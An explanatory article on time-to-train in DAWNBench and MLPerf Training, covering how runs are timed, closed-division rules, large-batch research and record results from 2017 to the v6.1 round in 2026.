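# Time-to-train: how DAWNBench and MLPerf measure the speed of AI training

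## What time-to-train measures and how it is timed

Time-to-train is the wall-clock time a computer system takes to train a machine-learning model to a fixed level of quality. It is the score in MLPerf Training, the benchmark that chip makers and cloud companies use to compare their AI training systems. The industry consortium MLCommons runs the benchmark. One of its working groups writes the rules and publishes results about every six months, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*. Time-to-train first drew competitors in DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University researchers opened in November 2017, and MLPerf adopted the measure the following year. The November 2026 round, v6.1, still times systems to a target level of accuracy, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026).

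A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training corrects them through a long series of small updates. In each update, the system runs a batch of examples (labeled photographs, say) through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The batch size is the number of examples used in each update, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data. At intervals, the system also tests the model on held-out data, examples the model does not learn from, because a model can memorize its training examples without getting better at new ones. Most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built or used for AI training, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training begins, such as the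 batch size and the learning rate, which controls how large each correction is.

### Two factors, and why throughput covers one

Time-to-train is a product:

time-to-train = epochs needed to reach the quality target × time per epoch

The quality target is the score on held-out data at which the clock stops. The time per epoch is the number of training examples divided by throughput, the number of examples the system processes per second. A few minutes of running is enough to measure throughput, but it determines only the time per epoch. Many of the tricks that raise throughput also raise the number of epochs needed to reach the target.

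Batch size is the standard example of why higher throughput may not shorten training. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) give figures from the first MLPerf round for ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. With batches of about 4,000 images, it took about 64 epochs to reach 74.9% accuracy. With batches of 16,000, it could take more than 80, which adds 30% to the computation. Throughput therefore has to rise by 30% before the larger batch saves any time, but someone who looked only at throughput would count the whole rise as a gain.

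Large systems use the larger batch size despite the extra epochs because updates must happen one after another, while accelerators can share the work within each update. ResNet-50 trains on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs. With the smaller batch size, each epoch takes about 310 updates, so 64 epochs take roughly 20,000. With the larger one, each epoch takes fewer than 80 updates, so 80 epochs take just over 6,000. A cluster with enough accelerators to process the larger batches quickly will finish sooner, although it does more arithmetic in total.

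Low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number with fewer digits, similarly makes every step faster but can reduce accuracy. Mattson and colleagues point out that the harm may appear only after tens of epochs, and that with some number formats the model never becomes as accurate as it would with full precision. In that case the model never reaches the target, however high the throughput.

Timing the whole run is expensive because the model has to be trained to completion, and several runs are needed because the result varies from one to the next. In the slides for their conference talk on the benchmark, Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2020) list both the cost and the variation as problems and call time-to-train the "least bad choice".

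### DAWNBench

Stanford DAWN's launch announcement, *Introducing DAWNBench*, begins with the question of whether published speedups can be combined. A method called meProp, which computes only part of the correction at each update, had sped up training 3.1 times on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers had sped it up 3 times on the same data. These results left open whether the two together would give a speedup of 9.3 times, whether combining them with very large batches would allow training on ImageNet in seven minutes, and how accuracy would be affected.

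There is no particular reason to expect the factors to multiply. Two shortcuts may save the same work, or their errors may compound until the model needs extra epochs or misses its target. Nobody could check this from the published numbers, because many benchmarks of the time measured throughput and did not report final accuracy. In *DAWNBench*, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues proposed timing training to a fixed accuracy instead, a measure then called time-to-accuracy. They supported the proposal with a small experiment in which the batch size with the highest throughput was not the best one to train with. Several earlier papers had used the measure, but DAWNBench was the first competition with many entrants to do so, according to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018).

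The first version had three data sets, each with its own target:

| Data set | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 93% top-5 accuracy (the right label is among the model's five best guesses) |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small images | 94% top-1 accuracy (the best guess is right) |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a passage | F1 score of 75 (overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) |

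Entrants could compete on training time, training cost, or the speed and cost of using the finished model. Coleman and colleagues defined training cost as the price in US dollars of reaching the target on reserved public cloud machines. They barred "spot" machines, the spare capacity that cloud companies sell at fluctuating prices. The easiest way to win on time is to rent more hardware, and the cost ranking offers some protection against this.

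DAWNBench fixed the task and the target but left almost everything else open. Entrants could design a new model, change the training procedure, write their own software, or bring a new chip. Some trained on small images first and enlarged them as training went on; others raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles. The Stanford group wanted this freedom because it aimed to find out which ideas work in combination, but the freedom was a defect for a buyer choosing between two chips. If one entry finishes in half the time of another, the cause may be the chip or a smaller network that happens to reach 93%, and the buyer cannot tell which from the result alone. Mattson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DAWNBench, give this as the reason it was hard to use DAWNBench to compare hardware and software platforms fairly.

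### Closed and open divisions

A consortium of companies and universities founded MLPerf and organized it like the industry bodies that had standardized server and database benchmarks in the 1980s. They kept time-to-train as the measure and split the competition into two divisions. In the open division, entrants may change the model and the training method but must use the prescribed data set and quality metric, much as in DAWNBench. In the closed division, every entrant must train the same model in a mathematically equivalent way. This requirement covers the starting parameters, the optimizer (the formula that turns errors into corrections), the training schedule, and the order in which the system goes through the data.

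For each benchmark, MLPerf supplies a reference implementation, a plain working program that defines the model and procedure. Submissions must be equivalent to it. Earlier speed claims had been hard to compare because models came in different variants, with at least five of ResNet-50 alone. The reference is deliberately slow, and Mattson and colleagues warn against using it to judge performance. Submitters rewrite it for their own chips and software, since code for one kind of accelerator often does not run on another.

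For each benchmark, MLPerf has a short list of hyperparameters that submitters may change, with limits on each. The rules cannot fix these values for everyone, because a system with a thousand accelerators needs a larger batch than a system with eight, and a larger batch needs a different learning rate. But without limits, a company with spare computing power could search through thousands of settings and win through tuning. MLPerf also permits "hyperparameter borrowing", in which a submitter may adopt a competitor's settings and resubmit once all entries are in, as long as nothing else about the hardware or software changes. Several entries improved this way in the first two rounds. Settings carried over between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, usually when the systems were of similar size.

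These arrangements are still in place. For one recent benchmark, which trains the language model Llama 3.1 8B, MLCommons lets submitters adjust only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up samples (those processed at the start of training, while the learning rate climbs to its full value). Borrowing must now be done by the Monday of the third week of review. In late 2024, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* said the closed division required the same model and optimizer as the reference, whereas a 2026 version, *Benchmark Suite Results*, mentions only the model. The shorter wording is probably a simplification and not a looser rule, because *Contributing*, MLCommons' guide for people who write reference implementations, still calls for an explicit list of allowed optimizers.

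### Where to put the quality target

Mattson and colleagues set the targets near the state of the art, although lower targets would make the benchmark cheaper to run, for two reasons. A shortcut may damage the model only late in training, and a run that ended early would not reveal the damage. Accuracy also varies much more in the early epochs, so a low target would make the finishing time depend more on chance. They set some targets slightly below the best published scores so that every software framework could reach them reliably. In the second round they raised several targets, including ResNet-50's, which went from 74.9% to 75.9% and remained there.

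The current guide gives a procedure for this. Whoever proposes a benchmark trains the model many times, plots accuracy against the number of updates, and picks a target just past the "knee", where the steep early rise levels off. Before the knee, the scores are too noisy. Far beyond it, the curve is so flat that a tiny difference in accuracy means a large difference in training time. Some 10 to 100 trial runs, differing only in their random seed, must all reach the target.

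Benchmarks based on large language models time only part of a training run, because a full run costs far too much. In the benchmark built on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, submitters start from the finished, published model and train it further on text it has to adapt to. They stop when its log perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 5.6. According to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training*, the task force first tried a starting point of its own, trained on 32 billion tokens (pieces of text), but runs from there varied too much. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B benchmark does start from scratch, but it covers only an early part of training, as AMD notes. Times from either benchmark are a fair basis for comparing two systems, but they don't show how long it would take to produce the model.

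### Starting and stopping the clock

Under Mattson and colleagues' rules, timing begins when the system first accesses any training or validation (held-out) data and ends when the model reaches the quality target on the validation data. Everything in between counts, including loading and preparing examples and testing accuracy.

The measured time excludes system initialization and data reformatting, which happen before the clock starts. Initialization is excluded because it depends on how administrators run a particular cluster. For example, they may run diagnostics on every machine before a job begins. Reformatting is excluded because a team does it once and then trains many times on the result, and because a compulsory file format would favor some systems over others. However, submitters may not move processing that belongs to training into the reformatting stage, such as cropping each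 image in several ways and saving the crops in advance.

The third exemption covers up to 20 minutes of creating the model, which includes compiling it into instructions for the chips. That time is negligible in an industrial run that lasts for weeks, but MLPerf uses much smaller, public data sets. A large cluster can get through some of them in minutes, so compilation could easily take longer than training. The cap keeps submitters from using compilers too slow to be practical. A published time of a few minutes can therefore exclude a longer, untimed wait beforehand.

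The clock stops only when a test shows that the model has reached the target. Frequent tests waste time, but if tests are rare, a run that just misses the target has to keep training until the next one. The guide describes this trade-off for a benchmark that is based on the language model GPT-3 and needed about 580,000 training samples. The working group chose to test every 24,576 samples. At that interval, testing takes about 8% of the total time, and a run that just misses the target has to train for about 4% longer.

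For the image generator Stable Diffusion, testing was so slow that the group excluded it from the measured time. The system saves copies of the model as it trains, and the submitter tests them afterwards to find which one reached the target. This departs from the original rule, which counted accuracy tests as part of that time.

### Repeated runs and limits on fast learning

Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same machine usually take different amounts of time. The original rules asked for 5 runs on vision tasks and 10 on all others. Mattson and colleagues chose these numbers so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% of one another for vision tasks and within 10% for other tasks. The score is the average time after dropping the fastest and slowest runs.

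MLCommons still drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, but the number of runs now depends on cost as well as variance. For v3.0, Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction* lists 40 runs for medical image segmentation, where a very small data set makes results erratic, and 3 for the large language model. If the usual rule applies to three runs, only the middle one counts. The most expensive benchmarks therefore have the fewest runs to even out chance variation.

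A larger change concerns the first factor in the product, the number of epochs. In a comparison of hardware, two closed-division systems with the same batch size and settings should need about the same number. If one needs noticeably fewer, the cause may be luck or a difference from the reference program that reviewers missed. MLCommons therefore introduced reference convergence points, which record how much training the reference implementation needs at a given batch size. Kanter listed them in a 2021 talk among the improvements to MLPerf's training method. The guide calls for points at three or more batch sizes, each from at least twice as many runs as a submission requires. For Llama 3.1 405B, the reference needs on average 313,344 samples at a batch size of 1,152 and 488,448 at a batch size of 4,608.

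A program then compares each submission with these records. According to Dell, a valid entry may not converge in fewer epochs than the reference allows. MLCommons' results page instead says that results that converged too fast are scaled back to the expected number of epochs. Either way, a closed-division entrant gains nothing by converging in fewer epochs than the reference, so its advantage has to come from the time per epoch.

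The check can also reveal a slow reference. *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, posted by the GitHub user psyhtest, includes the log of a failed test at a batch size of 32. The reference had needed an average of 215,040 samples across 20 runs, which set the minimum allowed at 206,333. The submission had needed only 180,576. The proposed remedies were new reference points from NVIDIA, or a longer warm-up and a different learning rate to slow the submission down. DAWNBench would have rewarded the faster convergence.

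### Review by competitors

Submitters do much of the enforcement. Each hands in its code, a description of its system, and the logs of its runs. A 2024 version of the MLCommons submission rules requires every submitter to review at least one other entry. An objection has to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee that includes every submitter tries to reach "grudging consensus" (the rules' term). If it can't, it votes, with one vote per organization. Members may vote on their own entries. The rationale given in the rules is that interests balance because each member's competitors are also on the committee.

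Relying on rivals to find violations seems reasonable, since they have both the expertise and the motive. The weakness is that the deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can see the code and the results after publication but not the arguments over them. The committee may also waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%, provided the submitter corrects it next time.

Published results carry a label for the system's availability. Customers can buy or rent "available" systems. "Preview" systems must become available within a time limit, which was originally 60 days or the next round, whichever came later. The 2024 rules extend the 60 days to 140. A third category covers experimental and internal systems.

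MLPerf has no overall score. Mattson and colleagues rejected one because any average implies a judgment about how much each task matters, and a company that trains recommendation systems would weigh the tasks differently from a translation company. Many submitters also skip some benchmarks, sometimes with good reason, since some models cannot be trained with the batch sizes that the largest clusters require.

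Time-to-train is also not adjusted for the size of the system. In the first two rounds, the results listed the number of chips beside each time, and measures of scale such as estimated cloud cost were optional. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* now require anyone who publicly compares two results to state any difference in chip count, division or benchmark version.

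## Experiments that test the measure

Time-to-train is a useful score only if repeated runs give similar times and a model trained for speed still works on data from outside the benchmark. Coleman, Kang, Narayanan and colleagues at Stanford tested both conditions in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*. They reran the top DAWNBench entries on rented cloud machines. For MLPerf's first round, v0.5, they used the official logs, which contain several runs per entry, and reran most of the available entries as a check.

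### Variation between runs

The group measured stability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean. (The paper's text has "variance" instead, apparently by mistake.) For DAWNBench's ImageNet entries, the coefficient ranged from 2.3% to 12.2%. For the official MLPerf entries, it was generally below 7% and always below 14%, except for multi-accelerator entries on the Transformer, a translation network. The paper omits the coefficients for those, but one of them, on 24 servers, needed a mean of 7.2 epochs with a standard deviation of 2.1, or 29% of the mean.

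With a variation of 14%, a single run of each system isn't enough to distinguish two systems whose times differ by 10%, though it is easily enough to show that one is twice as fast as the other. Under its original rules, MLPerf averaged eight of the ten runs for a translation entry, which would cut the variation to roughly 5%.

Most of the variation comes from the number of epochs. In the five large MLPerf entries that the Stanford group broke down, the time per epoch varied by less than 3%. In four of the five, the number of epochs varied more, up to 45 times as much. A throughput test would give almost the same result each time, but it would not capture the variation in how quickly the model learns.

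An average of finishing times also leaves out runs that never finish. The research group fast.ai had entered DAWNBench with a ResNet-50 trained on small images first, using cloud servers with eight GPUs each. The Stanford group reran the entry five times at each of four scales. Four runs reached the target on one server, three did on four servers, and all five did on 8 and on 16 servers. These results show no clear pattern with scale, and five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate well. The published time covers one attempt, but if the true success rate on four servers is 60%, getting a trained model would take about 1.7 attempts on average.

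### Accuracy on new data

Entrants try many settings on the same held-out images and keep the ones that reach the target soonest. Those settings could suit these images but produce a model that does worse on others. To test for this, the Stanford group collected 2,864 photographs from Flickr, all posted after January 1, 2014, so that none could be in ImageNet. They searched for the keywords attached to each ImageNet class, and a person marked each of the top five results as right or wrong. The final set covered 886 of the 1,000 classes.

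The six tested DAWNBench entries had top-5 accuracy between 91.3% and 92.6% on these photographs. A standard ResNet-50, trained without regard to speed, scored 92.2%. An MLPerf entry had 77.6% top-1 accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the standard network.

The Stanford group concludes that the fast models generalize nearly as well as ordinary ones, which seems right. Five of the six DAWNBench entries scored 0.3 to 0.9 points below the standard network. With 2,864 images, chance alone moves a score by about half a point, so the test rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one.

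The translation results show no loss of quality. On English-German test sentences from 2017 that were not used in training or tuning, the speed-optimized Transformer scored 26.78 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) and the slow reference version scored 26.60. For GNMT, an older translation network, the scores were 23.63 and 23.44. The optimized versions trained more than 50 times faster.

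### What extra servers buy

The same study compares small and large MLPerf entries for five models. Each server is an NVIDIA DGX-1 with eight V100 GPUs, and the Transformer's batch sizes are in tokens.

| Model | Servers | Batch size | Epochs | Throughput gain | Time-to-train gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 → 80 | 4,000 → 16,000 | 63 → 82 | 28.2× | 21.6× |
| Transformer | 1 → 24 | 10,000 → 492,000 | 2 → 6 | 10.9× | 3.6× |
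| GNMT | 1 → 32 | 1,000 → 8,200 | 3 → 5 | 10.9× | 6.5× |
| SSD (object detection) | 1 → 8 | 1,200 → 2,000 | 49 → 55 | 4.6× | 4.1× |
| Mask R-CNN (object detection) | 1 → 8 | 32 → 128 | 13 → 14 | 4.2× | 3.9× |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. For ResNet-50, 28.2 × 63/82 is about 21.6. For the Transformer, the number of epochs tripled, so a 10.9-fold gain in throughput produced only a 3.6-fold speedup in training time. Judging these systems by throughput would overrate the large Transformer cluster by a factor of three and the Mask R-CNN one by less than a tenth.

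The table also shows that 80 servers processed only 28.2 times as many images per second as one, a loss unrelated to the number of epochs. Much of this loss comes from communication. After each accelerator processes its share of a batch, all of them must combine their corrections before the next update can start. This took 65% of the time in the 80-server ResNet-50 entry and 71% in the 32-server GNMT entry, although both ran on fast dedicated networks. On Amazon's cloud, with a slower network, the share reached 77% for Mask R-CNN. The share is much smaller within a single server, at about 18% for fast.ai's ResNet-50, compared with 53% across several servers.

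The chips themselves also ran far below their maximum speed. The Stanford group compared each entry's arithmetic rate on a single accelerator with the chip's maximum and found rates as low as a tenth of it. The V100 has special circuits, called Tensor Cores, that can do 125 trillion low-precision operations per second, but fast.ai's ResNet-50 spent about 85% of its time on operations that did not use them. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, ResNet-50 reached 7.6 trillion operations per second out of a possible 15.7 trillion.

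Batch normalization and ReLU, two operations that people had assumed took little time, were part of the cause. Batch normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network, and ReLU replaces negative ones with zero. Both do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the chip mostly waits for its memory. Removing them raised 32-bit throughput by about 20%. Software can recover some of that speed by merging the two operations, so that the chip doesn't have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back. A winning time in 2018 was therefore much slower than the hardware allowed, and it depended heavily on the programmers.

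### Why large batches need more epochs

The correction computed from a batch is an average over its examples. It estimates the gradient, which is the correction that the whole data distribution would give, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each update about twice as useful. When the batch is very large, the estimate is already close to exact, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic but barely improves the update. The system then needs more examples, and therefore more epochs, to make the same progress.

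McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let S be the number of updates needed to reach a given quality and E the number of examples. S_min is the fewest updates that could ever be enough, with enormous batches, and E_min the fewest examples, with tiny ones. Then

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

and the critical batch size is

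B_crit = E_min / S_min

Since E is the batch size B times S, rearranging the formula gives E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit). The number of epochs therefore rises linearly with the batch size. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of updates. Above that size, a larger batch requires a lot of extra computation and saves little time.

In the table, the two ResNet-50 entries took 63 epochs with batches of 4,000 images and 82 epochs with batches of 16,000. These figures give rough estimates of 57 epochs for the minimum and 36,000 images for the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical batch size of about 15,000 for the same network, and cite other work that used batches of 64,000 without losing efficiency, perhaps because of newer techniques.

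They also proposed predicting the critical size from the "gradient noise scale". In its simple form, this is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the gradient. The noise scale gave the right order of magnitude on most of their tasks, from about 20 images for a small image-compressing network to at least 10 million observations for a system that plays the video game Dota 2. The derivation relies on assumptions that they acknowledge are unrealistic, including that every update uses the best possible learning rate.

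The noise scale grows during training because the gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the noise stays about the same. The critical batch size therefore depends on the quality target at which timing stops. A benchmark with a low target would make large clusters look worse than they are for training to full accuracy.

In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested the relationship on a much larger scale. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads (combinations of model, data set and optimizer) and counted the updates each needed to reach a goal error on held-out data. In every workload, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates, then saved less, and eventually saved nothing. The halving ended at a batch size between 16 and 8,192, depending on the workload, and the largest useful batch ranged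 from about 512 to about 65,536. Half the chips in a cluster that does well on one MLPerf benchmark may therefore add no speed on another.

Two other results from Shallue and colleagues support time-to-train as a measure. First, moderate changes to the goal error changed the number of updates needed but had little effect on the batch sizes at which the savings began to shrink and then stopped, so these limits depend little on the exact target. Second, they found no evidence that large batches make the final model worse, as long as the settings suit the batch size. Earlier studies reported such harm, but many of them tuned the learning rate for one batch size and used a rule of thumb for the rest. Shallue and colleagues retuned at every batch size, usually with 100 trials, and found no rule of thumb that worked in every case. However, they chose the search ranges by hand and acknowledge that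 these may have suited some batch sizes better than others.

### LARS and the cost of tuning

In its second round, v0.6, MLPerf began to allow LARS, an optimizer designed for large batches, on ResNet-50. LARS scales the updates to each layer separately. The winning entries in that round and the next used it with batches of 32,768 and 65,536 images, respectively. Google engineers then reduced the number of epochs needed at a batch size of 32,768 to 64. The straight-line estimate above gives nearly 110 for that batch size, and for an easier target.

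In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) tested whether LARS deserved the credit. Theirs was the first published comparison with a standard optimizer at that batch size. They replaced LARS with Nesterov momentum, a method from 1983, and allowed it the same 2,512 updates. Over 50 runs, both optimizers had a median accuracy of 75.97%. Nesterov momentum reached the 75.9% target in 34 runs and LARS in 35. On the language model BERT, the older optimizer Adam also matched or beat LAMB, a relative of LARS, at batch sizes where LAMB's inventors had reported that Adam fell behind. The Adam code in that earlier comparison lacked a standard correction, and its learning-rate schedule contained an error.

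So the gain came from careful tuning at least as much as from the optimizer. The way the learning rate rose during warm-up decided which optimizer scored higher and which reached the target. LARS led by 75.97% to 75.79% when the rate rose in a straight line, and Nesterov momentum led by 75.92% to 75.69% when it rose along a quadratic curve.

This supports the objection that time-to-train counts only the final training runs and ignores the search for good settings. The searches that Nado and colleagues list for Nesterov momentum total more than 900 trial runs. They started from a well-tuned LARS program whose tricks they could read in public MLPerf code, and a team with a new model would have no such starting point. Tuning matters most when training must reach the target in as few updates as possible, as in a speed competition. When Nado and colleagues raised the limit from 2,512 updates to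 6,000, several optimizers passed the target with little tuning.

MLPerf's limits on tuning and its rule on borrowing settings address this problem. They work well for fairness between entrants, but they don't help a buyer who wants to train something new, because the published time still leaves out the time spent finding the settings. The closed division also can't show whether a different optimizer would be faster, since its rules prescribe which optimizers entrants can use. MLCommons later set up a separate benchmark, AlgoPerf, to test that.

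Entrants could also choose which runs to submit. According to Nado and colleagues, only four of an entrant's five ResNet-50 runs had to reach the target, and the entrant could try any number of sets of five. LARS reached the target in 35 of their 50 runs, and at that rate about 53% of sets would qualify. The official MLPerf entries in the Stanford study's table never missed their targets, but that may be partly because the companies chose which sets to submit.

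### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from image and translation networks trained on V100-era chips with several passes over a data set. The largest entries in the Stanford study used 640 processors, and its figures for communication and idle capacity can't be carried over to current machines. Its 14% bound on variation can't be carried over either, because today's large language-model benchmarks use different models and far fewer runs. The Flickr test has no clear counterpart in a benchmark that starts from a finished model and trains it a little further.

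Training with large batches still takes more samples in total. In MLCommons' reference runs for Llama 3.1 405B, quadrupling the batch size from 1,152 to 4,608 cut the number of updates by a factor of only 2.6, from 272 to 106. These figures imply a critical batch size of about 5,000 samples under the formula from 2018.

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) later measured what the critical batch size depends on by training language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used a stricter definition, the batch size at which training needs 20% more examples than it would with the most efficient batch. By their fitted curves, doubling the size of the model raises the critical batch size by only 6% if the amount of text stays the same, but by 39% if the text doubles too. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports the same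 pattern. Developers who train on more text can therefore use more chips at once without wasting computation.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the noise scale on the OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers took copies saved at different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at a range of batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not leave the model noticeably worse. The noise scale underestimated this batch size by several orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam.

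Exact figures still depend on the method. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) chooses safe batch sizes with a formula based on the work of Zhang and colleagues. The formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for 10.4 billion tokens of text. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a different training method and reports that batches of 2 million tokens did almost no harm with the same amount of text. The two results may not conflict, because the definitions differ, but a formula fitted to one training method is unreliable for another.

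Merrill and colleagues also found that the critical batch size starts near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling them twice during training, they trained the 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates. MLPerf's benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B covers only early training. If that model behaves like OLMo, the benchmark penalizes large batches, and therefore large clusters, more than a full training run would.

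## Competition results from 2017 to 2026

The first ImageNet entries in DAWNBench, in late 2017, took more than a week to reach 93% top-5 accuracy and cost over $1,000 on rented machines. By the April 2018 deadline, Google had cut the time to about 30 minutes with 128 TPU v2 chips. The cheapest run, also Google's, cost about $50 but took more than seven hours on one device with four TPU chips. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* reports that time and cost both fell "by orders of magnitude" in the contest's first version. The leaderboard stayed open, and in 2019 Huawei reached the same target in under three minutes on 128 V100 GPUs.

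### ResNet-50 and GPT-3 in MLPerf

MLPerf's ResNet-50 times do not continue the DAWNBench series, because MLPerf fixed the network and set a top-1 target. The benchmark ran from the first round in 2018 to v4.1 in late 2024, the last round for which MLCommons lists it. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, produced its first results in 2023 and left after the same round. These were the fastest times in six of the rounds:

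| Round | Benchmark | Fastest time | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5, December 2018 | ResNet-50 | 6.3 min | 640 V100 GPUs |
| v0.6, July 2019 | ResNet-50 | 1.3 min | 1,024 TPU v3 chips |
| v0.7, July 2020 | ResNet-50 | 0.5 min | 4,096 TPU v3 chips |
| v3.0, June 2023 | GPT-3 | 10.9 min | 3,584 H100 GPUs |
| v3.1, November 2023 | GPT-3 | 3.9 min | 10,752 H100 GPUs |
| v4.0, June 2024 | GPT-3 | 3.4 min | 11,616 H100 GPUs |

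By 2020, thousands of chips could train ResNet-50 in half a minute. Such a short run shows little about how those chips would handle a job that lasts for weeks, so ResNet-50 had become much less useful for testing large systems, though it was still useful for small ones.

MLCommons reports speedups of more than three times for GPT-3 on systems with over 10,000 accelerators. Between v3.0 and v4.0, the record time fell by a factor of 3.2 and the number of GPUs rose by about the same factor.

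### Llama 3.1 405B and the v6.0 round

Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-3 in 2025. In v5.1, in November of that year, the fastest system trained it to the target in 10 minutes, as NVIDIA reported. The record fell to 7.07 minutes in v6.0, in June 2026, on 8,192 GPUs. NVIDIA's chips held the fastest time on every benchmark in both rounds. The table compares the records on the seven v6.0 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | v5.1, November 2025 | v6.0, June 2026 |
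|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | not yet in the suite | 2.02 min, 8,192 GPUs |
| gpt-oss 20B | not yet in the suite | 7.43 min, 512 GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min, 5,120 GPUs | 7.07 min, 8,192 GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min, 512 GPUs | 4.46 min, 1,024 GPUs |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 0.40 min, 512 GPUs | 0.4 min, 512 GPUs |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 12.5 min, 1,152 GPUs | 17.1 min, 512 GPUs |
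| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendation) | 0.71 min, 64 GPUs | 0.67 min, 64 GPUs |

The v6.0 figures also come from NVIDIA, but other companies ran some of the winning systems. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits Microsoft's Azure with the Llama 3.1 405B record and the cloud company CoreWeave with the DeepSeek-V3 record. CoreWeave also submitted DeepSeek-V3 results from smaller clusters, with times of 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 3.09 minutes on 4,096.

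MLCommons (2026) counted 24 organizations in the round, which submitted 95 different systems built around 13 kinds of accelerator. Most of the submitters sell servers or cloud computing. The number of cloud systems had more than doubled in six months, and 60% of all systems had more than one server.

AMD's entries were mostly much smaller than NVIDIA's largest. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of statements by the submitters, AMD says its MI355X fine-tunes Llama 2 70B 3.5 times as fast as its first MLPerf Training entry, which used the older MI300X. It also calls the MI355X "competitive" with NVIDIA's B200 on the two smaller Llama benchmarks. For the first time, AMD's own submission included training on more than one server, with FLUX.1 on 64 MI325X GPUs. Oracle, working with AMD, trained the same model on 512 MI300X GPUs. AMD describes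 this as matching NVIDIA's largest entry, though it matched the number of GPUs and not the training time.

Google focused on DeepSeek-V3 in v6.0 because the model resembles those its cloud customers use. Google mentions NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, in its statement, so at least part of that entry ran on NVIDIA hardware rather than Google's own TPUs.

### The v6.1 round

Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to the Blackwell generation, first appeared in v6.1 in November 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), training DeepSeek-V3 took 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs and 8.03 minutes on the same number of GPUs in the older GB300 system. A Vera Rubin system with 256 GPUs took 16 minutes. NVIDIA set the round's fastest DeepSeek-V3 time on a GB300 cluster of 10,240 GPUs. Koparkar reports that Azure entered a GB200 cluster of the same size. Vera Rubin was fastest on the other six benchmarks.

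One of those, new to the suite, trains the language model Qwen3.5 397B by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. In the method used, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A system therefore has to generate a lot of text as well as update the model, and a cluster may be fast at one and slow at the other. The best time was 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs.

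As in the rest of MLPerf Training, the clock stops when the model reaches a set quality target. In an earlier reinforcement-learning benchmark, which trained a program to play Go, the target was winning half its games against a saved opponent. MLCommons last used that benchmark in v2.1.

Google (2026) published 10 results in v6.1, on its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Only NVIDIA's platform had results on all seven benchmarks.

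### What "DeepSeek-V3 in two minutes" means

CoreWeave announced its v6.0 record under the headline "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes". It later added the word "Benchmark" after the model's name. The correction matters because the benchmark starts from a fully trained DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are used for any one token. According to MLCommons (2026), the benchmark's working group replaced the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, with one compatible with Llama 3. The router then sent far too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. This imbalance lasted for about half of a benchmark run, whereas in real training it is confined to an early stage. The group therefore trained the model for 50 updates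 to even out the load, and every submitter starts from the resulting model.

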